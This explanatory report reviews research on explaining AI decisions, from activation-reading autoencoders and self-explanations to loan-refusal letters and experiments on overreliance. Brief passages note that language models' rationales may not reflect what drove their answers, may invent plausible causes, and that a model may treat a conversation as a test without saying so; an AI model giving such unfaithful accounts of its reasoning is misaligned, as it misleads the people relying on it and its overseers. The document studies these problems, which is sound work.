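*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making a model's internal states easier to read. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes a set of activations in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In the trained versions, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

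Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the researchers used the method on an early version that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Asking the model for a reason might not have revealed this.

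Editing the descriptions can also change the model's output in a predictable way. In one test, Claude had to complete a rhyme, and the description of its internal state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited description back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's state. This worked only about half of the time, with the new line ending in "mouse" or "house".

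But the descriptions are also text from a language model, and they sometimes contain false details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check them in other ways.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this method and two others that read activations help an AI agent predict how edits to a prompt will change a model's answer. None of the three improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also think that someone could have guessed the causes in the published case studies, including the Russian answers, from the behaviour alone.

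Internal tracing may still be useful despite this result. The test excluded interventions such as replacing Texas with California, which provide the best evidence about causes. It also used only behaviours that researchers could explain by editing prompts. Internal methods may be most valuable when researchers can't do that, for instance when they want to know whether a model treated a conversation as a test without saying so. But in such cases it is also hard to check whether the method is right.

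### Relying on a reason that may be wrong

Self-explanations contain useful information on average, but any particular one may be wrong. As with attributions, this matters more to a loan applicant than to developers, who can rerun the model to test an explanation. The applicant usually cannot, and she cannot infer from an average gain of 30% whether her explanation is one of those that would mislead every reader.

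Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by "actionability", meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They see this as a complement to faithfulness, because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. They also doubt that current tests measure faithfulness well, since a language model's answer can change because of a comma or from one run to the next.

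One of their suggestions is to treat a self-explanation as an argument for a person to assess. A model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses, perhaps with different models generating the arguments for different diagnoses, and the doctor would decide. This avoids much of the problem because the doctor can check each argument against the patient's records and medical knowledge, and if an argument is sound, it hardly matters why the model produced it.

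Checking whether a model's stated reasons are sound works less well for someone who wants to contest a decision that a bank's model has already made, because a sound argument can conceal what the model responded to. That person would need evidence about the cause, such as a counterfactual test, which the bank would have to repeat several times in case the answers vary.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using language models to put the results of other explanation methods into plain words. The bank could first calculate attributions or test counterfactuals, and a language model would then only have to describe the results. The model might still omit a factor or invent a cause, so they recommend fixed output formats and a separate check of the text.

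## Wording and presenting a reason

Once a bank knows what its model responded to, it still has to decide how much to tell the applicant and in what words.

### What people expect of a reason

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list. A good explainer also considers what the listener already knows and believes. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "most people like you default" is a poor answer to an applicant who asks why the bank refused her a loan.

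The comparison the applicant has in mind determines which causes belong in the answer. Suppose she asks why the bank refused her now when it approved her a year ago. She had the same income of 30,000 then but no debt or missed payment, which gave her exactly the 50 points she needed, so the answer is her debt and the missed payment. Suppose she asks instead why her neighbour got a loan and she didn't. He has the same debt but an income of 50,000 and no missed payment, so the answer is her lower income and the missed payment.

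Both answers are faithful to the model, but after the second one she might conclude that her debt doesn't matter. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that people overgeneralise partial explanations. Stating the scope ("compared with your neighbour") helps, but according to the paper it is probably not enough, because nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out, and readers must understand the caveats to use them.

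Choosing only one or two causes can conflict with faithfulness even more directly. The comparison applicant used for the attributions has an income of 40,000, a debt of 10,000 and no missed payment, and he scores 55. Giving him any one of the refused applicant's three details would lower his score to 45, so the bank could truthfully call her income, her debt or her missed payment reason enough for a refusal. But each of these answers wrongly implies that she would otherwise have got the loan, since changing any one of the three to match his would leave her with at most 35 points. A bank that can choose one reason may also choose the one she already expects.

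The bank can catch this before sending a short explanation by changing only the details the explanation mentions and rerunning the model. If the decision stays the same, the letter should say so.

### One refusal, three readers

The applicant might receive this letter:

> We refused your loan because you scored 15 points and we require 50. The reasons are your income of 30,000, your debt of 30,000 and a missed payment. With the same debt and missed payment, you would have needed an income of 65,000. If our record of the missed payment is wrong, please tell us. Correcting it would not be enough by itself, but you would then need an income of only 45,000.

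She can learn from this what would have led to approval and which record to check. It leaves out the formula and an option she might find easier, an income of 50,000 with a debt of 20,000. The law may require the bank to tell her more.

The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the refusal, and needs something different:

> The score is 15, and the pass mark is 50. Without the missed payment, the score would be 35, so correcting an error there would not change the decision by itself. The income figure is also worth checking. The model uses only income, debt and missed payments, so savings or a new job contract would not affect the score.

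This version shows how far the applicant is from approval and what information the model does not use. It omits advice for the applicant and anything a loan officer already knows about lending.

The auditor needs to be able to repeat the calculation:

> The applicant has an income of 30, debt of 30 (both in thousands) and one missed payment. The score is 20 + income − 0.5 × debt, minus 10 for a missed payment and minus another 10 if debt is also above 20. The application scored 15, below the threshold of 50, and was refused. Compared with an income of 40, debt of 10 and no missed payment, the Shapley values are −10 for income, −15 for debt and −15 for the missed payment. Rerunning the model without the missed payment gives a score of 35. The model version, data sources and officer's decision are attached.

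This record does not identify a main cause or include advice, and most applicants would find it useless. But all three versions come from the same calculation, so the auditor can use the record to check whether the letter was true.

Readers in the same role also differ in how much of an explanation they can follow. Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,088 Dutch citizens for *The artificial intelligence divide* and found that those with the least AI knowledge and skill were typically older and less educated. A letter that suits the average customer may therefore be too hard to follow for the people who most need help.

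### Combining general and specific explanations

Experiments can test whether a particular wording improves understanding. Wang (2026) did this with film and news recommendations in *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. A specific explanation might be that a film stars an actor from another film the user watched, while a general one might be that the system recommends popular genres. Users given a combined explanation read that the system compares a film's features with their profile, and that this science fiction film was a 75% fit.

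The film experiment, published as *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), had 277 participants. One group saw no explanation, and the other six saw a general, specific or combined one, either as text alone or with illustrations. Participants' perceived and actual understanding of the system were both highest with combined explanations, and about the same with general and specific ones.

The text-only version of the combined explanation also modestly increased trust and improved attitudes to the system, but these gains disappeared when the researchers added illustrations. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the combined explanations longer, and that those who looked longer understood more. People spent about as much time on the illustrated versions as on the text-only ones. The combined explanations contained more information, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from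 mixing the two kinds and how much from the extra information.

In the news experiment, a combined text again improved understanding compared with no explanation, but mainly for people with more knowledge of AI, better skills and more positive attitudes towards it.

These results support adding a general sentence to the applicant's letter, such as "We score every applicant on income, debt and missed payments," but offer little support for adding pictures. However, someone reading about a film has much less at stake than someone reading a loan refusal, and may read less carefully or with less anxiety.

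### Feeling informed and being informed

People can find an explanation helpful without understanding more. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a copy of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants. The managers then saw a second version with one of three additions: a list of important features, counterfactuals, or the model's general ranking criteria. For each version, they rated qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness, and answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, for example that the person in second place had more suitable skills.

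All three additions raised the average ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but scores on the factual statements mostly did not improve. Each cell in the table gives the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the addition. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Addition | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
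| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Random guessing would produce an average of 1.67, so none of the groups did very well. The one large improvement is doubtful because, as Kalff and Simbeck point out, that group started with an unusually low score. Fatigue may explain some of the declines, since everyone saw the plain dashboard first and no group saw it twice for comparison. The extra text could also have lowered scores even if it helped people understand the ranking, because the statements tested how well they read the screen.

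In all three groups, managers who rated their own AI literacy highly scored worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low. Asking users how expert they are may therefore be a poor way to decide which explanation to show them.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested simulatability by asking 200 people to predict whether a program would label restaurant reviews positive or negative. Participants first studied 20 examples, which revealed some of the program's quirks, such as labelling "Average food at best" positive. Some saw each word highlighted by importance, some saw the same importance values in a bar chart, and others saw no explanation.

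The program felt more predictable to people who saw highlighting than to those who saw bar charts, but the format had no detectable effect on how well they predicted its labels. When the researchers made the program behave more randomly, people predicted its labels less accurately but felt just as able to predict them. Across all participants, the correlation between felt and actual predictability was only 0.05. People who trusted the program more tended to make worse predictions, after accounting for other factors. With 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations. But it shows that choosing a format by asking users how well they understand the system might not improve their actual understanding.

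Hong and Roth's volunteers likewise became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their predictions hardly improved. Wang's experiments show that explanations can improve actual understanding too, but researchers have to test readers to know whether they have.

### Numbers and confidence

A number may look precise but still be easy to misread. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) studied AI estimates of how many people match the personal details in an anonymous online post. The lower the number, the easier it is to identify the author. If the author mentions that she is a woman in the United States, about 170 million people match. If she adds that she plays tennis, the number falls to about 11 million.

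The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character checks a draft post with such a tool. The five designs included a raw number, a meter and a rating of low, moderate or high risk. Each participant saw three and wrote about what the character would think and do next, which produced 132 responses. In 98 of them, the character's view of the risk changed, usually with anxiety or other negative feelings. In 79, the character avoided being identified.

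In six responses, the character felt relieved, and at least two of these responses were based on a misreading. One participant found an estimate of 20 people reassuring, although it means a very high risk. The participant quoted the comic as describing a match with "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide". Taken literally, that would be about 400 million people, so the wording may have caused the mistake. The study had no comprehension test, so it cannot show how common such misreadings are. The participants were also imagining someone else's reaction to a tool they had never used themselves.

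In 32 responses, the character doubted the estimate, often because it was unclear how the tool had produced it. Krsek and colleagues recommend explaining where the estimate comes from, avoiding jargon and suggesting ways to reduce the risk without abandoning the post.

A confidence score can be just as ambiguous. If a bank's software displays "refuse, 70% confident", a loan officer might think that 70% of similar applicants default, that 70% of such refusals are correct, or that 70 out of 100 equally good models would refuse. A better label would state what the percentage counts. A clearly labeled score would help the officer decide which cases to examine more closely, but it would give the applicant little to act on. None of these comprehension experiments compared the same explanation with and without a confidence score, so they do not settle whether to show one.

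### How much to show, and when

There is some evidence that people prefer short explanations. In research on recommendations, Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2025), in *f-RecX*, found that about 20 words was the best length and that people left one in three explanations unread. They also stress that small type, low contrast or a position far down the page can make a good explanation useless.

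A bank could explain the loan refusal in fewer than 20 words: "Your income is too low given your debt and missed payment. An income of 65,000 would have been enough." But this version leaves out the invitation to correct the record of the missed payment. The bank could put the short version at the top of the letter and the rest below.

More detail can also make people feel better informed. In *Influence of explanation design on consumer behavior*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments on AI recommendations in fields such as insurance and health care, where customers find it hard to judge quality. More detailed explanations increased both perceived understanding and reassurance, although the researchers had expected them to overload people. Detail improved perceived understanding less when customers could request the explanation than when they saw it automatically, the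 opposite of what the researchers had expected. However, as the managers in Germany showed, people's feeling that they understand is weak evidence that they do.

Long lists of reasons may slightly weaken people's sense that a decision is their own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) asked 557 students, mostly of business, to imagine making decisions at work, such as whom to hire, with advice from an AI system. Half saw a brief recommendation, and the other half saw six to eight reasons for it. The sense that the decision was their own averaged 3.73 out of 5 among those who saw the reasons, compared with 3.84 among the others. The difference was statistically significant in two of the six scenarios tested.

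Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list makes people feel they are only approving a decision the system has already made. They propose adapting explanations to personality, partly because students who were more open to new experiences felt slightly more autonomy with the detailed version. That difference, 0.06 points, is too small to justify giving people different explanations. The experiment also compared only two amounts of detail, so it does not show whether two reasons are better than four. A loan officer who feels less responsible may check less carefully, but the students' ratings do not show whether this happens.

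The loan example suggests a better rule than a fixed limit on the number of reasons. The letter should include enough reasons that the applicant does not draw a false conclusion about what would have changed the decision. If that takes three, giving only one for brevity would mislead her.

Showing the essential reasons by default is safer than waiting for a request, since an applicant who does not know about a wrong record has no reason to ask about it. Further detail can be optional, though some people will not use it. In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, 21.3% of the participants who could type in their own sentences and see how the program labelled them never did. Using this tool had no detectable effect on how well people predicted what the program would do.

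People could experiment with that tool but not have a conversation with it. Miller regards explanation as a social exchange in which the listener can ask follow-up questions, which is a good argument for dialogue but not a test of it. According to Zhang and colleagues, static explanations are still the most common, and interactive ones mostly let users ask for clarification or try out changes. A dialogue would let the applicant choose the comparison herself, for example by asking why the bank had approved her last year. If a language model wrote the answers, though, it could invent a plausible reason each time she asked a follow-up question. The bank could reduce this risk by having the language model rerun the scoring formula for each question. If she asked whether paying off her entire debt would have been enough, the formula would give 40 points, so the answer would be no.

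## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer could fully understand an explanation and still approve the wrong applicants. Researchers therefore test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people cases with known answers and comparing how many they get right with different kinds of help.

### How the experiments work

In the standard design, one group decides alone, a second also sees an AI system's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Only comparing the second and third groups shows what the explanation adds, because the advice may help by itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of which let participants answer alone before seeing the advice and then change their answer. This order shows whether someone gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. When participants see the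 advice from the start, researchers can tell only whether the final answer matches it.

Researchers then look separately at the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. This lets them distinguish overreliance from underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

People's average accuracy can rise because they follow an AI more often, even if they are no better at noticing its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 choices between two options, and people cannot tell when it is wrong. If they follow it 70% of the time, they accept 52.5 of the 75 correct recommendations and reject 7.5 of the 25 wrong ones, which makes 60 correct decisions. If they follow it 80% of the time, they accept 60 correct recommendations and reject 5 wrong ones, which makes 65, but they also accept 20 wrong recommendations instead of 17.5. If the AI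 were right in only 40 of 100 choices, the same change would lower the number of correct decisions from 46 to 44.

An experiment cannot reveal overreliance if the AI is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its pilot had this limitation, since it included only cases with correct advice.

Results are mixed. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, who may be less able than a loan officer or doctor to check an explanation against their own knowledge.

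### More agreement without better judgment

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was more accurate in these studies than the people it was helping. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Participants could have improved just by following the AI's recommendations more often.

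Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for the logic questions.

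People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low, to make people more sceptical. This did not significantly improve accuracy either.

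*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in more detail. In its experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings from a German website, and three car experts had decided the correct answers. Participants saw an overall verdict on each price from a language model, GPT-5.1, and some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Half of each group also saw written explanations. The AI was right on 75% of the listings.

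| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance, which here equals the share of correct decisions, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Most of this gain came from people following the AI more often, and their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice hardly changed. People who saw only the overall verdict followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a difference of 11.6 points. With all the additions, the figures were 77.4% and 64.6%, a difference of 12.8 points.

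The separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details were meant to warn people when the two conflicted, but showing them made almost no difference in those cases. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so the same error could affect both.

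Written explanations did somewhat better than separate verdicts. Across both ways of showing the verdicts, they raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, with no statistically detectable drop in how often participants rejected wrong advice. However, each participant saw only four listings with wrong advice, so a small drop would have been hard to detect. Participants also never learned which of their decisions were right, which made it difficult to work out when to distrust the AI.

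Mishra and colleagues cite two broader findings that fit this result. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. A separate meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

### The persuasive effect of a written reason

Written reasons seem to persuade people most when there is no fact to check. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In a real competition on health equity, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 entries should go on to the next round. They judged some entries without AI help and others with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, shown either alone or with a written rationale.

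Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. The rationales made no significant difference when the criterion was objective. When the criterion called for personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and volunteers.

GPT-4 wrote these rationales itself, and they did not necessarily describe what had determined its recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if they could read a rationale. Lane and colleagues take this as early evidence of closer scrutiny, but screeners who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to find reasons against it.

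The experiment could not establish whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows which of the 48 early-stage projects deserved to advance. MIT Solve says AI assistance brought reviewers closer to expert evaluations and helped novices most, but warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas with high potential. Comparing reviewers with experts would not reveal this problem if the experts also undervalued unusual ideas.

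In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a task with clearer answers. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, meaning that it was specific and recognised effort. "Good job", for example, is not enough. Participants judged 20 examples in each of five conditions: alone, with GPT-4's verdict, and with the verdict plus a written reason, highlighted words or both. The researchers set GPT-4's accuracy at 80%.

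| | Correct, tutors | Correct, panel | Agreed with wrong verdicts, tutors | Agreed with wrong verdicts, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and written reason | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict with both | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

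Written reasons significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on it. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Explanations also slowed people down. The tutors took 5.9 seconds per example with only a verdict and 10.3 seconds with a written reason.

The first row shows why experiments need a group without AI. People who did not see GPT-4's verdicts still gave the same wrong answer in just over half of the cases where it erred, presumably because these examples were difficult for everyone. An overreliance rate of 75% therefore does not mean that the AI misled people in 75% of these cases. Each condition included only four wrong verdicts, and the first five verdicts were always correct, to keep participants from losing confidence in the AI. Starting with correct verdicts may have encouraged people to trust it too much later.

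In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such mixed results. They asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice, and showed some of them which features of each case had influenced the AI. They measured harm by how often someone abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer harmful changes. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and assigned more of the responsibility to it, which was associated with more harmful changes. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong answer.

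This somewhat supports the worry that a loan officer who feels less responsible will check less carefully. But the experiment randomized only whether explanations were present. The roles of trust and responsibility are statistical inferences from what participants reported, so another factor, such as a general liking for technology, could explain part of the pattern.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

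Explanations would be especially valuable if they let experts recognise when a model's reasoning was faulty, whether or not its answer was correct. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

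Each clinician first saw two patients without AI, and average accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the areas of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
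|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model. They reduced the damage by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could have made the damage slightly worse or undone more than half of it.

The heatmaps often pointed to the fault, but readers may miss a model's bias even when an explanation reflects it faithfully. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A heatmap shows only where the model found something, so to recognise the error,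 a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was outside the lungs, and ideally work out that the model was responding to age.

In another medical experiment, clinicians were harder to mislead. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a skin disease study that compared a prediction alone with predictions explained by similar images, heatmaps or text from a language model. People without medical training judged more accurately whether moles were cancerous when they had AI help, but largely because they deferred to it. Text explanations increased this deference most. Participants without training trusted the text whether it was right or wrong, and found it more convincing when it was vague.

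Primary care clinicians, who had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses, mostly caught the AI's errors and did best with the prediction alone. One of the researchers suggests that clinicians compare the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while beginners use it to form an opinion. Training may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups had different tasks. The biased X-ray model misled clinicians despite their training, perhaps because its advice was plausible, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia.

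### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes too much effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people have no reason to check more often. For example, someone guessing a meal's calories from a photograph gains little from an explanation that lists the calories of each ingredient, because checking it would mean guessing those as well.

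The researchers tested this idea with mazes, in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. In most of the experiments, the suggestion was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line tracing the AI's route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

- **Difficulty of the task.** In mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the line had no detectable effect on overreliance. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, where finding the exit alone was hard work, it reduced overreliance and also improved accuracy.
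- **Difficulty of the explanation.** When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), overreliance was higher than with the line and no lower than without an explanation.
- **Visibility of the error.** In one version, the line turned blue after passing through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

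If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five, checking every suggestion can earn a person at most 10 cents per maze on average with the higher bonus, but only a fifth of a cent with the lower one. A check that takes a minute may be worthwhile with the higher bonus but is hardly worthwhile with the lower one. An explanation that shortens the check to a few seconds can make it worthwhile even for a small reward.

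These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were unusually well suited to showing it. Every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible error, and anyone who found it knew that the answer was wrong. Most explanations of real models do not let people check the answer this way. If a loan officer learns that debt lowered an applicant's score by 15 points, she still cannot tell from that whether the applicant will repay.

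Real work can sometimes resemble the maze task. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran two experiments for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In the first, 48 employees at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score for how likely the product was to be faultless, and about half also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

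Accuracy in the table is the average of people's accuracy on normal images and their accuracy on images with a defect or lesion, so that the many normal images do not dominate the result.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
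| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps improved both kinds of decision. Workers with heatmaps detected 93.0% of the defects and took no longer than workers without them, who detected 82.0%. The experiment's strengths were that the participants knew the products and that the task closely matched their normal work.

The radiologists' improvement looks more like the result of the used-car experiment, because they followed correct advice more often but also overruled wrong advice less often. They identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions both with and without heatmaps. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, as the share of healthy X-rays they cleared rose from about 68% to 77% with heatmaps. That is still a benefit, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

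Judging by their reported accuracy, the two AI systems were each wrong on only five images, so a different set of errors might have considerably changed the figures for overruling wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvements to experts' ability to compare a heatmap with what they know. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board, so they could compare the highlighted spot in both images to see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, which may be why heatmaps helped them less with the AI's errors.

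Other results for heatmaps are weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Conditions under which explanations help

An explanation is most likely to help people catch errors when it directs them to something they can check quickly and independently. A loan officer told that an application was "refused partly because of a missed payment in March" can check the applicant's bank statement for March. A Shapley value of −15 for the missed payment would not help the officer check whether the record is correct, because the value is calculated from that record.

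The officer also needs enough time and a reason to carry out the check, and the knowledge to interpret the result. If a bank expects a decision every 30 seconds, even a short check takes up much of that time. If the bank also never tells officers which of their decisions turned out badly, they have little chance to learn when the model fails.

When people see the explanation may also matter. In the skin disease study, people who saw it before making their own diagnosis deferred to the AI more. A bank could therefore ask officers for a provisional decision before showing them the model's output, but people who have committed themselves may reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier work on features that force people to think, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. These features reduced overreliance, but people also followed less of the correct advice.

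When people cannot check the advice, an explanation may still improve decisions by making them follow a good system more often. The same explanation would do harm if the system were less accurate than its users, or accurate in general but wrong about a particular group.

### Why people avoid explanations

Most of these experiments show participants the explanation automatically, whereas people at work can often choose whether to open it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments from December 2025 in which the economist Alex Chan gave people that choice. Participants acted as loan officers for a private lender and decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only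 about 45% chose to see an explanation when given the option.

Some participants earned more if the loan was repaid, which gave them a financial reason to favour the low-risk borrower. They were more likely than others to look at the prediction but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially after learning that it might involve race and gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details.

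Participants with a financial interest in the prediction therefore seemed to avoid the explanation because it might reveal discrimination, not because they disliked extra reading in general. If it had, they would have had to choose between their bonus and a fair decision. A lender could create the same conflict by paying its officers according to repayments and making explanations optional. Its officers would then be least likely to open the explanations that might reveal discrimination.

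People can also undervalue explanations when fairness is not involved. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate, so the gap was not a sign of risk. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the AI had misjudged the borrower, and if it had not, the rating might still be sound. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through this reasoning, by 23.7%.

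Loan officers may often know something about an applicant that the model does not. They can use an explanation to check whether that knowledge matters to the output. If they don't realise this, they may think their own knowledge makes the explanation unnecessary.

### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Given these mixed results, one could argue that people do not need explanations from a system that has proved accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it relieved pain. Most members of the English citizens' juries reasoned similarly about stroke diagnosis and kidney matching. On this view, researchers should test a system thoroughly and tell people how often it is right, instead of giving them reasons that may be unfaithful, misleading or unread.

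The main reply is that a system's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate people are when they use it. Four of the experiments allow a direct comparison.

| | AI alone | People with AI advice | People with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | 75% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Tutors' praise, both groups, written reason | 80% | about 72% | about 74% |
| Factory defects | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
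| Lung lesions | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

In every experiment, people who saw only the AI's advice did worse than the AI would have done alone. When they also saw an explanation, they did slightly better than the AI in the factory and radiology experiments, but still much worse in the other two. A hospital that knew only that its AI was 82.2% accurate could not predict how accurate radiologists using it would be.

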